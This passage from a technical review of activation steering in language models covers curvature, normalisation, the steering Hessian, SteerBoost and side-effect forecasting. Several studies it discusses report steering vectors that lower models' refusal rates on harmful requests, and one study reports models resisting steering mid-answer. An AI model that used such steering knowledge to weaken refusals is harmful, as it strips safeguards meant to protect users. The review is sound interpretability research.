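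Reversals that aren't caused by the labels can happen only if J differs between prompts. Bigelow and colleagues rule this out when they derive their constant shift in log odds, because they assume that the model reads the concept from every activation with the same weights. Billa found some evidence for a fixed readout when comparing concepts. He scored the target token by applying the output layer directly to the steering vector, and on three models this score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. But the score doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't explain why the effect differs between prompts for the same concept.

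In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared the Jacobians of single layers at activations from different prompts and found strong correlations. They therefore compute each layer's Jacobian once, at an average activation, and reuse it for every prompt.

The whole path from the steering vector to the output may vary more than these correlations suggest. Each layer adds its output to its input, so every layer's Jacobian includes the identity matrix, which could explain some of the agreement. A vector added at layer 13 of a 32-layer model also passes through nearly 20 more layers. J is the product of those layers' Jacobians, so small differences in them can accumulate.

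*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models describe the layers' local behaviour better as language models grow. This supports the first-order formula, but larger models may still respond differently to the same vector on different prompts, because a linear fit can be accurate around each prompt's activation and have a different slope at each one.

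### Why the effect bends as strength grows

The gradient itself changes as steering moves the activation. Adding a second-order term accounts for this:

effect ≈ α (v · g) + ½α² (vᵀHv)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, and vᵀHv is the curvature of the score along v. Suppose that the curvature is −0.4 on prompt A and 0.4 on prompt B. The formula then gives these effects:

| α | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
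|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

On prompt A, the benefit peaks at α = 2.5 and disappears at 5. Prompt B looks anti-steerable at α = 1, but steering works on it from α = 1.5 upwards. (The formula is only an approximation, and at large α the terms it leaves out take over.)

But curvature can't explain the negative slopes that Tan and colleagues measured. The second-order term is the same at α and −α, so it doesn't affect a slope fitted to strengths symmetric around zero. In the table, the slope over α = −1, 0 and 1 equals v · g, which is 1 for prompt A and −0.3 for prompt B. The negative slopes on their anti-steerable prompts must therefore come from the gradient or from higher odd-order terms. Curvature could explain some of the reversals that Braun and colleagues found, because they compared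 α = 1 with no steering.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) provides some direct evidence of the predicted shape. It steered a model at layer 16 and measured how far the model's activations were from those of a reference dataset. As α varied, this distance followed a rough parabola at layer 16 and at four later layers, with its minimum at similar values of α. The paper measured activations rather than behaviour, so a behaviour score could follow a different curve.

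The disturbance to the model's predictions as a whole has no first-order term. Wang and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a small push,

KL ≈ ½α² (vᵀGv)

where G combines the Jacobian with the output layer's sensitivity to the final activation. Doubling a small α therefore doubles the first-order effect on the behaviour but quadruples the overall disturbance.

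The disturbance also depends heavily on the vector's direction. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that affect the output was 2% to 17% of the 768 available, depending on the layer. A small component of a vector can therefore cause most of the disturbance.

For each prompt, FishBack uses G and g to calculate the direction that changes the concept by the required amount with the least disturbance. Wang and colleagues tested it on three verb changes, such as turning "run" into "runs". When CAA and FishBack changed the concept equally, CAA disturbed unrelated words more, by a median factor of 1.4 on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models exclude the deepest layer tested. CAA still did better in about 30% of cases. The comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached the required change, so it doesn't show how often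 CAA failed outright. FishBack also requires a lot of computation, with a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each case.

### Normalisation

The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, a step called normalisation. These parts therefore respond to the activation's direction and hardly at all to its length. Steering affects them mainly by turning the activation towards v, and the same vector turns a long activation less than a short one. A vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 50 turns it by 11 degrees. If the activation has length 100, the turn is only 6 degrees.

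The starting angle matters too. An activation of length 50 that already lies at 30 degrees to the vector turns by only 5 degrees.

Normalisation also shrinks everything else in the activation. Adding a vector of length 100 at right angles to an activation of length 50 leaves the original content at 45% of its usual size after rescaling. This is one way strong steering can drown out the user's question.

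In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much activation lengths vary in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and late layers of the Llama and Qwen models. Lengths varied far more in Gemma, which they tentatively attribute to Gemma placing the normalisation step differently.

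Differences in activation length are therefore a weak explanation for the wide spread of slopes that Tan and colleagues found on older Llama and Qwen models, and an even weaker one for reversals. Adding v with a positive α turns every activation towards v, and the activation's length affects only how far it turns.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether a concept is encoded in an activation's direction or its length. They trained linear classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on lengths alone. The classifiers trained on full and rescaled activations did almost equally well, while those trained on lengths alone were close to chance.

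An activation's length can still affect the quality of the text. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a CAA vector and then restored each activation's original length, the results hardly changed. But in another test, they turned every activation sharply toward the steering direction, to a cosine similarity of 0.7. Making them 20% longer than the originals cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

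Keeping the activation's length fixed may leave too little room for the rest of its content. For example, if an activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 without lengthening it shrinks its original content to 71% of its original size. The later layers then add their outputs to a stream in which the user's prompt has less weight.

### The steering Hessian

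Azizi and colleagues use curvature to explain why CAA backfires. They choose a target token for each behaviour, such as "I" for the start of a refusal, and define a loss:

L(v) = mean over prompts of −log p(target token | prompt, steered with αv)

The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to v. Each eigenvector is a direction in activation space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Azizi and colleagues call the 15 directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative, the sharp directions. Estimating them from 12 prompts takes about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

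They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours: positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, respectful replies and refusal. They used three layers for each combination of model and behaviour, giving 36 conditions. Only 1% to 5% of a CAA vector's squared length lay along the sharp directions. When they steered with that part alone, the wanted token was less probable than the unwanted one on 53% to 100% of prompts, depending on the condition. They conclude that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions.

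These rates don't establish a reversal, because the score lacks an unsteered baseline, as it does in the paper's first-token results for CAA. In 19 of the 36 conditions, the sharp part scored no higher than 86%, the top of the range where most random vectors scored.

Azizi and colleagues also rescaled the sharp part before testing it, apparently to the full length of the CAA vector. A part with 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length has only 10% to 22% of its length, so this rescaling would make the part 4.5 to 10 times as strong as it is inside the vector.

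The results on written answers are more convincing because they include an unsteered baseline. The rescaled sharp part reversed the behaviour in all 9 conditions for sentiment and in 9 of 10 for correcting misconceptions. On refusal, it produced mostly incoherent text.

The proposed remedy is to subtract the sharp part from the CAA vector and steer with the rest. This gave better-written answers than ordinary CAA in all 25 conditions, with 50 answers in each. The table shows refusal rates on harmful requests, with ranges over the layers tested.

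| Model | No steering | CAA | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The gains were much smaller for correcting misconceptions. In a repeat with 200 answers per condition, removal raised the score by 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Removing the sharp part clearly helped at these settings, but that doesn't confirm the explanation. Azizi and colleagues argue that reversals happen because the effect of a sharp direction varies erratically from prompt to prompt. Curvature averaged over 12 prompts can't show such variation, because the main term in the steering Hessian depends on the squares of the slopes, and squaring removes their signs. Slopes of 2 and −2 on two prompts give a mean square of 4, the same as slopes of 2 and 2. A direction can therefore be sharp because it moves every prompt strongly the same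 way. Testing the explanation would require measuring each prompt's slope along the sharp directions and seeing how often the sign differs between prompts.

The cleaned vector may also work better simply because it changes the model's predictions less. On Llama, the sharp part made up 2.6% of the vector's squared length, but removing it cut the KL divergence from the unsteered model's predictions by a factor of three to four. Lowering the steering strength α might have given ordinary CAA some of the same benefit, but the main tests on written answers used a fixed α of 3 or 5 for each behaviour.

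In a separate comparison at layer 10 of Qwen, ordinary CAA produced a 92% refusal rate, and removing the sharp part raised it to 100%. So whether CAA fails on refusal depends a good deal on the set-up.

Billa also found that steering was weaker at more sensitive layers. He measured sensitivity by adding random vectors 1% as long as the activation at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and recording how much the logits changed. Across five kinds of question, the rank correlations between sensitivity and steering effect ranged from −0.73 to −0.99. But steering worked better at later layers in this experiment, so any measure of sensitivity that falls with depth would produce a similar correlation.

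### Activations that no prompt can produce

Steering may also fail because it gives the later layers an activation that no text would produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering.

A model with a limited vocabulary and context window has a finite number of possible prompts, and each produces one activation per token at a given layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering can move one point exactly onto another only if the scaled steering vector αv equals the difference between them. Mishra and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for a model that starts from random weights, and extend the result to trained models and mean-difference vectors. Someone could still construct a vector that matches the activations at one token,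 but the two sequences would almost surely differ at the next.

The proof rules out only exact matches with natural activations, so it doesn't predict incoherence. A steered activation could still lie very close to a natural one, just as 0.333001 is very close to a whole number of thousandths without being one. The theorem holds for any fixed non-zero strength, including one too small to change any word of the answer. It also applies equally to prompts on which steering works, does nothing or backfires, so it can't explain the difference between them. A useful explanation would need the distance from the steered activation to the nearest natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

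Their experiments give limited evidence about that distance, from three models with at most about a billion parameters. The algorithm they used tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and looks for a matching activation. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The closest token was still usually the one in the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. Steering had moved the activation away from its original value without bringing it near that of any other token tried.

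The paper's examples of steered answers are still fluent. The same behaviour can arise from quite different activations. When Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour into the prompt, the model's answers became more like the steered answers, while its activations moved further from the steered activations. This is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that examples and steering combine predictably, because their model describes the probabilities of answers rather than the activations.

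Braun lists unnatural activations among the possible causes of unreliable steering and expects the risk to grow with steering strength. This is plausible, since the later layers were not trained on such activations. But incoherent text is not enough to confirm this cause, because strong steering also makes the text collapse into a few repeated words in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no later layers.

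### Recovery during generation

The later layers can partly cancel a change within a single run. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews research on self-repair, in which the rest of a model makes up for a component that a researcher has deleted. Normalisation causes part of this effect, because a deletion can shorten the residual stream, and rescaling then enlarges what remains. Most of this research is about deleting components, so it is only indirect evidence about added vectors.

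A model can also recover later in its answer, while the user is still adding the vector. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation of probability.

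Such restarts appeared in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers from this model, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. The rate of successful recovery was below 1% in each of four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive.

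The off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, without the model detecting the vector. In the paper's tests, an unsteered model given the beginning of a steered answer to continue restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When steering continued, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of the restarts succeeded.

The paper also tested whether relevant text keeps the answer on topic after a restart. It compared three kinds of steered text from 447 successful recoveries, using a judge's rating of relevance.

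| Steered text | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Written from the start of the answer | 8.7 |
| Written after a relevant passage from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
| Written after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

Relevant context therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The paper suggests that internal mechanisms might contribute to the rest, but selection could also produce some of the gap, because the 447 cases were included for having better text after the restart than before it. The continuations in the second row were not selected this way.

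An experiment that switched off 26 sparse-autoencoder features associated with self-correction provides better evidence for an internal contribution. Successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers, while switching off random features did not reduce them.

The prompt also affects whether the model recovers. When an added instruction told the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A user's wording can weaken a vector's effect well after the answer has begun.

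Even so, this kind of recovery can explain only a small share of steering failures. The paper's count included only explicit restarts, so it may have missed less explicit ones. But the vectors it tested pushed answers towards an unrelated topic, and a sycophancy or honesty vector may not produce any off-topic text to trigger a restart.

In other tests, the effect of steering grew over the course of the answer. Azizi and colleagues used CAA at α = 3 and compared steered and unsteered next-token predictions at each position. The KL divergence between them roughly doubled over the answer on Qwen and grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens on Mistral. These runs added the vector at every token, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* concludes is necessary for a lasting effect.

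*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal forum post, predicts that the range of usable strengths will shrink as models improve, because they will recover from weak steering and lose ability under strong steering. Its author steered Gemma 3 models with the difference between "owl" and "hawk", trying to make them call a caracara (a falcon) an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. This is weak evidence that models recover from steering, because the test covered only three questions and used very simple vectors. The author suspects that larger models mostly recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a false answer hard to produce even if the models never corrected themselves.

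## Predicting the outcome for a new prompt or concept

Some methods predict the outcome of steering from only the unsteered model or the steering vector, so a developer can use them before steering. Others use the first few tokens of a steered answer to predict how the rest will turn out. Side-effect predictions cover changes in behaviours other than the intended one.

### Before any steering

Most forecasts, such as directional agreement and linear accessibility, rate a whole concept or vector rather than a single prompt. Billa found that a developer can measure accessibility on a smaller model, since its values on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked concepts by their steering effect on Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85. More complex geometric measures add little to these forecasts. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested manifold capacity, which measures how few random dimensions are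 enough to separate the positive and negative activations. It correlated with steerability at 0.47 to 0.76, and the signal-to-noise ratio correlated more strongly on every model.

The kind of behaviour is also a rough guide to whether steering will work. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering Llama 3.1 8B worked slightly better than prompting it for misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4) and personality traits. It worked much worse than prompting for persona archetypes (67.1 against 88.7) and public figures. The paper suggests that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge of a particular character. This pattern is based on only five categories of behaviour.

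Khan and colleagues predict how strongly a user must steer with a single sparse-autoencoder feature to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The user adds the feature's direction in place of v. Their main predictor, neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity between that direction and its 50 nearest neighbours among the autoencoder's other features. A user can calculate it without any text and without running the language model.

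Among features that reached the threshold, those in denser neighbourhoods tended to need weaker steering. The rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and about −0.2 at both layers tested on Llama-3.1-8B. Khan and colleagues explain that adding one feature's direction also pushes along its neighbours' directions, so a smaller α is enough if those neighbours also promote refusal. The neighbours of easily steered features were closer to the average refusal direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.13 against 0.04 for the others. But that average came from the selected features themselves, so a feature with many selected neighbours would score higher almost automatically.

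Density ranks features without predicting the α that each one needs. A regression on the geometric and activation measures explained at most 7% of the variation in required strength. One reason may be that Khan and colleagues tried only eight strengths, and most features needed 2, 3 or 5. For the coarser question of whether an α of 3 or less is enough, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.82. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen easy feature ranks above a randomly chosen hard one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

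On Gemma-2-2B, the density of a feature's neighbourhood predicted the required steering strength better (correlation −0.44) than the change in refusals in a trial run at α = 1 (−0.34). On Qwen3-8B, features in denser neighbourhoods were more likely to miss the threshold, and density was unrelated to the required strength among the features that reached it. These results cover only refusal, which was scored by a keyword search that caught only 57.5% of refusals in a check. Density may help a developer shortlist features, but only on a model where someone has confirmed that the relationship holds.

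Predicting the outcome for a single prompt requires information about that prompt. Gadgil and colleagues' layer predictor uses text embeddings. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses the model's activations on a maths problem before it answers. A classifier uses these activations to predict whether the unsteered model will get the problem wrong, and the system steers only when the classifier predicts a wrong answer. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME competition problems.

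Steering only when the classifier predicts that the model would otherwise fail protects answers that were already correct, some of which steering had made wrong in earlier experiments. But the classifier predicts only the outcome without steering. It isn't trained to distinguish the failures that steering would correct from those it would leave wrong.

### SteerBoost

Fan and colleagues predict the outcome from the beginning of a steered answer. They trained a classifier called SteerBoost on the labelled answers in ASTEER to predict whether a full answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. It works in four steps:

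1. The user steers the model as usual but stops after six tokens.
2. The user gives the prompt and those same six tokens to the unsteered model, which processes them in a single pass without writing anything.
3. A program compares the steered and unsteered activations at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, in the steered layer and in six later layers, the last of them 15 layers further on.
4. A gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns the comparisons into a probability for each label.

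The steered and unsteered runs have to use the same tokens. If the unsteered model wrote its own answer, its text would soon differ from the steered model's, and the comparison would mix the effect of the vector with the effect of the different text.

SteerBoost makes four main comparisons. In this invented example, v = (1, 0), and the unsteered activation h at a later layer is (3, 4) on both prompt A and prompt B. The steered activation h' is (6, 4) on A and (3, 7) on B.

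| Comparison | Formula | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | ‖h' − h‖ | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement of the change with v | cos(h' − h, v) | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement of the result with v | cos(h', v) | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Similarity to the unsteered activation | cos(h', h) | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Steering moved the activation equally far on both prompts, but on prompt B the later layers rotated the change away from v. At the steered layer, the change is always αv and its agreement with v is always 1, so this kind of difference can appear only in later layers. SteerBoost also tracks how the comparisons change from the first token to the later ones, and its inputs include α and the length of v.

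The classifier relied most on the two measures of agreement with v, so the direction of the change was more informative than its size. No single layer dominated.

### How accurate the early prediction is

Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and tested it on new prompts for those concepts and on 30 concepts not used in training. They report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predictions of that label that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Because each label counts equally, a classifier that always predicts the most common label scores poorly.

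The table shows macro-F1 for mean-difference vectors, with ranges over the three small models in ASTEER.

| Inputs to the classifier | Known concepts | Unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |
| The four comparisons only | 0.74–0.76 | 0.71–0.72 |
| α and the length of v only | 0.68–0.78 | 0.52–0.64 |

For vectors from a trained classifier, the full set of inputs gave 0.68 to 0.74 on known concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen ones.

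The bottom row uses only α and the length of v, which the user knows before the first token and which are the same for every prompt. These two values still give a macro-F1 of up to 0.78 on known concepts. Vectors for different concepts have different lengths, so the decision trees can probably use the length to identify the concept, then predict the outcome from the strengths that usually work for it. The outcome of very weak or very strong steering is also easy to predict on almost any prompt. Because Fan and colleagues pool all concepts and strengths, their scores don't show how well SteerBoost separates two prompts steered towards the same concept at the same α.

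SteerBoost finds 87% to 93% of over-steered answers and 68% to 77% of under-steered ones. It has more trouble identifying successes, and labels 20% to 37% of them as under-steered. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in activations between steering that is barely strong enough and steering that isn't. A developer who abandoned every answer labelled under-steered would lose many good ones. SteerBoost also can't identify anti-steerable prompts, because its under-steered label covers both steering that has the opposite effect and steering that has none.

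A simpler classifier that uses one steered activation does about as well as SteerBoost on known concepts if the user picks the best token and layer. But the best position differs between models and kinds of steering vector, and the simpler classifier's score drops by 9 to 13 points out of 100 on unseen concepts. A raw activation contains a lot of information about the particular concept, whereas SteerBoost's comparisons describe how the effect of steering spreads through the layers, which seems to generalize better to new concepts.

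### How much the first tokens reveal

For mean-difference vectors, the first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of feature importance, which measures how much each input improved the trees' predictions during training. SteerBoost looks at four positions, so an even split would have given those two tokens 50%. Inputs from neighbouring tokens overlap, so an early token may receive a high importance score even when a later one would have been as useful. The first two tokens therefore hold much of the usable information, but the figure doesn't show that they determine the outcome.

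Separate evidence suggests that early tokens can have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, steering only the start of a response changed the format of the final answer, even when the model reasoned in between. The paper does not establish whether the vector changes a lasting internal state or the model simply continues in the manner of the text it has already written.

Some outcomes develop too late to show in six tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B occasionally recovered partway through an answer, and an early prediction could easily have missed those recoveries. Loss of coherence is probably the larger problem, since the repetition that Herbster and colleagues measured built up over nine turns of conversation.

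### Using the prediction to choose a strength

SteerBoost guides the search described earlier, which tries up to 20 strengths on each prompt and stops at the first success. To rank the strengths, the user generates six tokens at each one and compares the predicted chances of success. With mean-difference vectors, this search reached about 98% of the success rate of trying all 45 strengths, with about 11% as many generated tokens. Results were only slightly worse on unseen concepts.

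Much of the reduction in tokens comes from stopping at the first success. Trying strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first one that works uses just over a quarter of the tokens of a full search, and SteerBoost reduces that to 11%. The 98% is a share of the prompts that at least one strength can steer, so it doesn't measure how many prompts have no success window.

### Early responses are not effect modifiers

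An effect modifier is a feature of the prompt that is fixed before steering. Nearly everything SteerBoost measures depends on the steering vector v, even the unsteered activations, because the unsteered model is run on tokens that the steered model generated. The user knows only α and the length of v in advance, and both describe the treatment rather than the prompt.

SteerBoost may predict very well whether steering will work, but only after steering has begun, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start. The developer can use the prediction to decide whether to discard the first six tokens and start again with another α or without the vector, but has to hold those tokens back from the user in the meantime.

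SteerBoost also predicts only the outcome with steering, not whether steering changed it. This makes no difference in ASTEER, because the dataset excludes prompts that already succeed without steering. But ordinary users will send some prompts on which the model would have shown the behaviour anyway. SteerBoost wasn't trained on such prompts, and a correct prediction of success on one of them wouldn't mean that steering had helped.

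### Side effects of single features

Khan and colleagues left open whether features that are easy to push also disturb more of the model. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) studied this kind of disturbance for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction, with α = 1, at the last token of many Wikipedia passages and measured the effects.

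Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in logits on each passage and the mean change over all passages. If stability is low, the same steering makes different words more likely in different contexts. Collateral is the number of other features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05.

Duan predicted both from properties available before steering, such as how crowded the feature's direction is, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly the direction would affect the logits if applied to them directly. To test this, Duan ranked new features by how clean their predicted effects were and steered with the best and worst groups on new passages. The test ignored the sign of the cosine and divided collateral by the size of the change in logits. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values, and the test results for the main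 set of predictors on each model.

| Model | Stability | Collateral | Difference between the best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Stability 0.61 against 0.54, collateral 3.5 against 4.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Stability 0.88 against 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Collateral 0.43 against 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Collateral 0.21 against 0.28 |

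The last column lists only statistically clear differences. On the two larger models, stability was about 0.2 in both groups, so even the features with the best predictions changed the logits quite differently from one passage to the next. The passages included many on which the feature is normally inactive. Choosing a different feature would have done little to make the effect more uniform across contexts.

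The best single predictor of collateral also differed between models. On GPT-2 it was crowding, and features with more crowded directions caused more collateral. On Pythia and Llama it was the direct effect on the logits. A developer would therefore have to refit the method for each model. Together, the GPT-2 finding and Khan and colleagues' results raise the possibility that the features that are easiest to push also cause the most collateral, but the strongest evidence for each half of that claim comes from a different model.

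### Side effects across 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on behaviours that people would recognise, such as empathy, use of analogies and strictness of refusal. They built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each vector, they steered on 96 prompts at five strengths, within a range where the text did not degenerate, and sampled four answers at each strength. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of steering one behaviour on another is the slope of the second behaviour's score against the steering strength α, averaged over the prompts.

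Steering vectors often affected behaviours other than their target. About a third of the tested side effects were statistically clear on Gemma-3-4B, and about half were on the other two models. The median clear effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance on each model, with many vectors making answers either longer and more helpful, with more examples and suggestions, or shorter and plainer.

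Steering towards behaviour A often affected behaviour B differently from how steering towards B affected A. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict when steering with v_A affects behaviour B differently from how steering with v_B affects behaviour A. By the first-order formula from the previous section, steering with v_A changes B's score by about α(v_A · g_B), while steering with v_B changes A's score by about α(v_B · g_A), where each g is the gradient of that behaviour's score. Suppose v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8), g_A = (1, −1) and g_B = (0.6, 0.8). Each vector promotes its own behaviour, and their cosine similarity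 is 0.6, but v_A raises B's score by about 0.6α while v_B lowers A's by about 0.2α.

Raw cosine similarity explained 1% to 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of five variants explained up to 23%, though the best variant differed between models. A common safety check measures a new vector's similarity to the refusal direction, but this similarity did not correlate positively with the vector's measured effect on refusal. A low similarity is therefore not evidence that a vector won't affect refusals.

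### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's score from the activation four or five layers after the steered one. They also fit a matrix W that predicts this later activation from the activation at the steered layer. The forecast for steering behaviour i is then

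predicted effect on j = (W v_i) · r_j

W maps the steering vector v_i to the change it produces in later layers, and the probe r_j measures how much that change looks like behaviour j. The formula can also be written v_i · (Wᵀr_j), which is the first-order formula with Wᵀr_j in place of the gradient. Unlike the real gradient, Wᵀr_j is the same for every prompt, so this method can't predict that a side effect will appear on one prompt but not on another.

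The table compares the forecast with raw cosine similarity. The rank correlations are between the predicted and measured effects of a newly steered behaviour. The last two rows show how often each method got the direction right for the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
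| Correct direction, cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct direction, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |

Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast clearly beats that, but its small lead over cosine similarity in predicting direction could be due to chance. It ranks the effects better than cosine similarity does, though its correlations are still far below the limit of 0.83 to 0.91 set by measurement noise. These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, and they fall to between 0.22 and 0.30 when all 67 behaviours are included.

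The forecast is poor at identifying the largest side effects. The tenth of effects that it predicted would be largest included only 18% to 23% of the actual largest tenth, although it predicted the direction of the effects in that actual largest tenth correctly at least 90% of the time. The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected, since some behaviours shift under almost any vector. A developer who has already measured several vectors can therefore find the largest effects better by averaging past results for each behaviour.

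All of these figures rely on the judge's ratings. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours, the correlation between those ratings and the judge's reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

### Differences between the six prompt sets

The 96 prompts came from six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Ong and colleagues average over all six, so a vector that made answers more cautious about code and less cautious in fiction could appear to have no side effect on caution.

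A split-half check on Gemma-3-4B tested whether the differences between sets were reproducible. When every effect was estimated separately for each set from two halves of the data, the halves had a correlation of 0.66. Subtracting each effect's average over the six sets, which leaves only the differences between sets, lowered the correlation to 0.28. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts this to a reliability of about 0.44 for the full data, so more than half of the variance in the measured differences would be noise. Some side effects probably do depend on the kind of prompt, but 16 prompts per set are too few to identify which.

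The study also can't show how often a vector's intended effect reverses between prompt sets, because it excluded vectors that clearly helped on one set and backfired on another. It counted a vector as valid only if the vector moved its target behaviour the right way in at least one set and never clearly the wrong way in any. This left 52 of the 67 vectors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen.

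## Estimating effects from prompt features and deciding when to steer

To decide whether to steer a prompt, a developer needs to estimate the effect from features that exist before steering begins. SteerBoost can't provide this estimate because it needs six steered tokens first. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the conditional effect τ(x) among patients, voters or customers with features x. Most of their methods also apply to steering, where estimation is easier because a developer can observe the same prompt's outcome with and without steering.

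### One outcome per person

In an ordinary trial, each person provides either Y(1) or Y(0), so researchers can't train a model on the difference. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, compare several ways around this. The simplest, the T-learner, fits one model μ̂₁ to the treated people and another, μ̂₀, to the untreated, and subtracts their predictions:

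τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

Separate models of the treated and untreated groups may each predict outcomes well, yet the difference between their predictions may estimate the treatment effect poorly. Künzel and colleagues give an example in which the treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1, but only 10 people receive it. With so few points, a careful researcher fits a straight line to the treated group, while the large untreated group supports a more complex curve with two jumps. Subtracting the curve from the line gives an estimated effect that also jumps, although the true effect is constant.

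Their X-learner avoids this in three steps:

1. Fit μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ as before.
2. Fill in each person's missing outcome with a prediction. This gives an imputed effect of Y − μ̂₀(x) for a treated person and μ̂₁(x) − Y for an untreated one.
3. Fit one model to the imputed effects of the treated group and another to those of the untreated group, then take a weighted average of the two.

In the example, nearly all the weight goes to the model for the treated group, whose imputed effects rely on the well-estimated μ̂₀. The jumps cancel before that model is fitted, so a straight line fitted to the imputed effects is nearly flat.

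No method performed best in all of their simulations. The choice of method also matters less when there is a lot of data. They reanalysed an experiment in which 38,218 registered voters received a letter threatening to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, and 191,243 received nothing. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. The T-learner and a method that fits a single model to everyone gave estimates with a correlation of 0.99. They also found some evidence of a backlash among a small number of people who had voted only once in the previous five elections.

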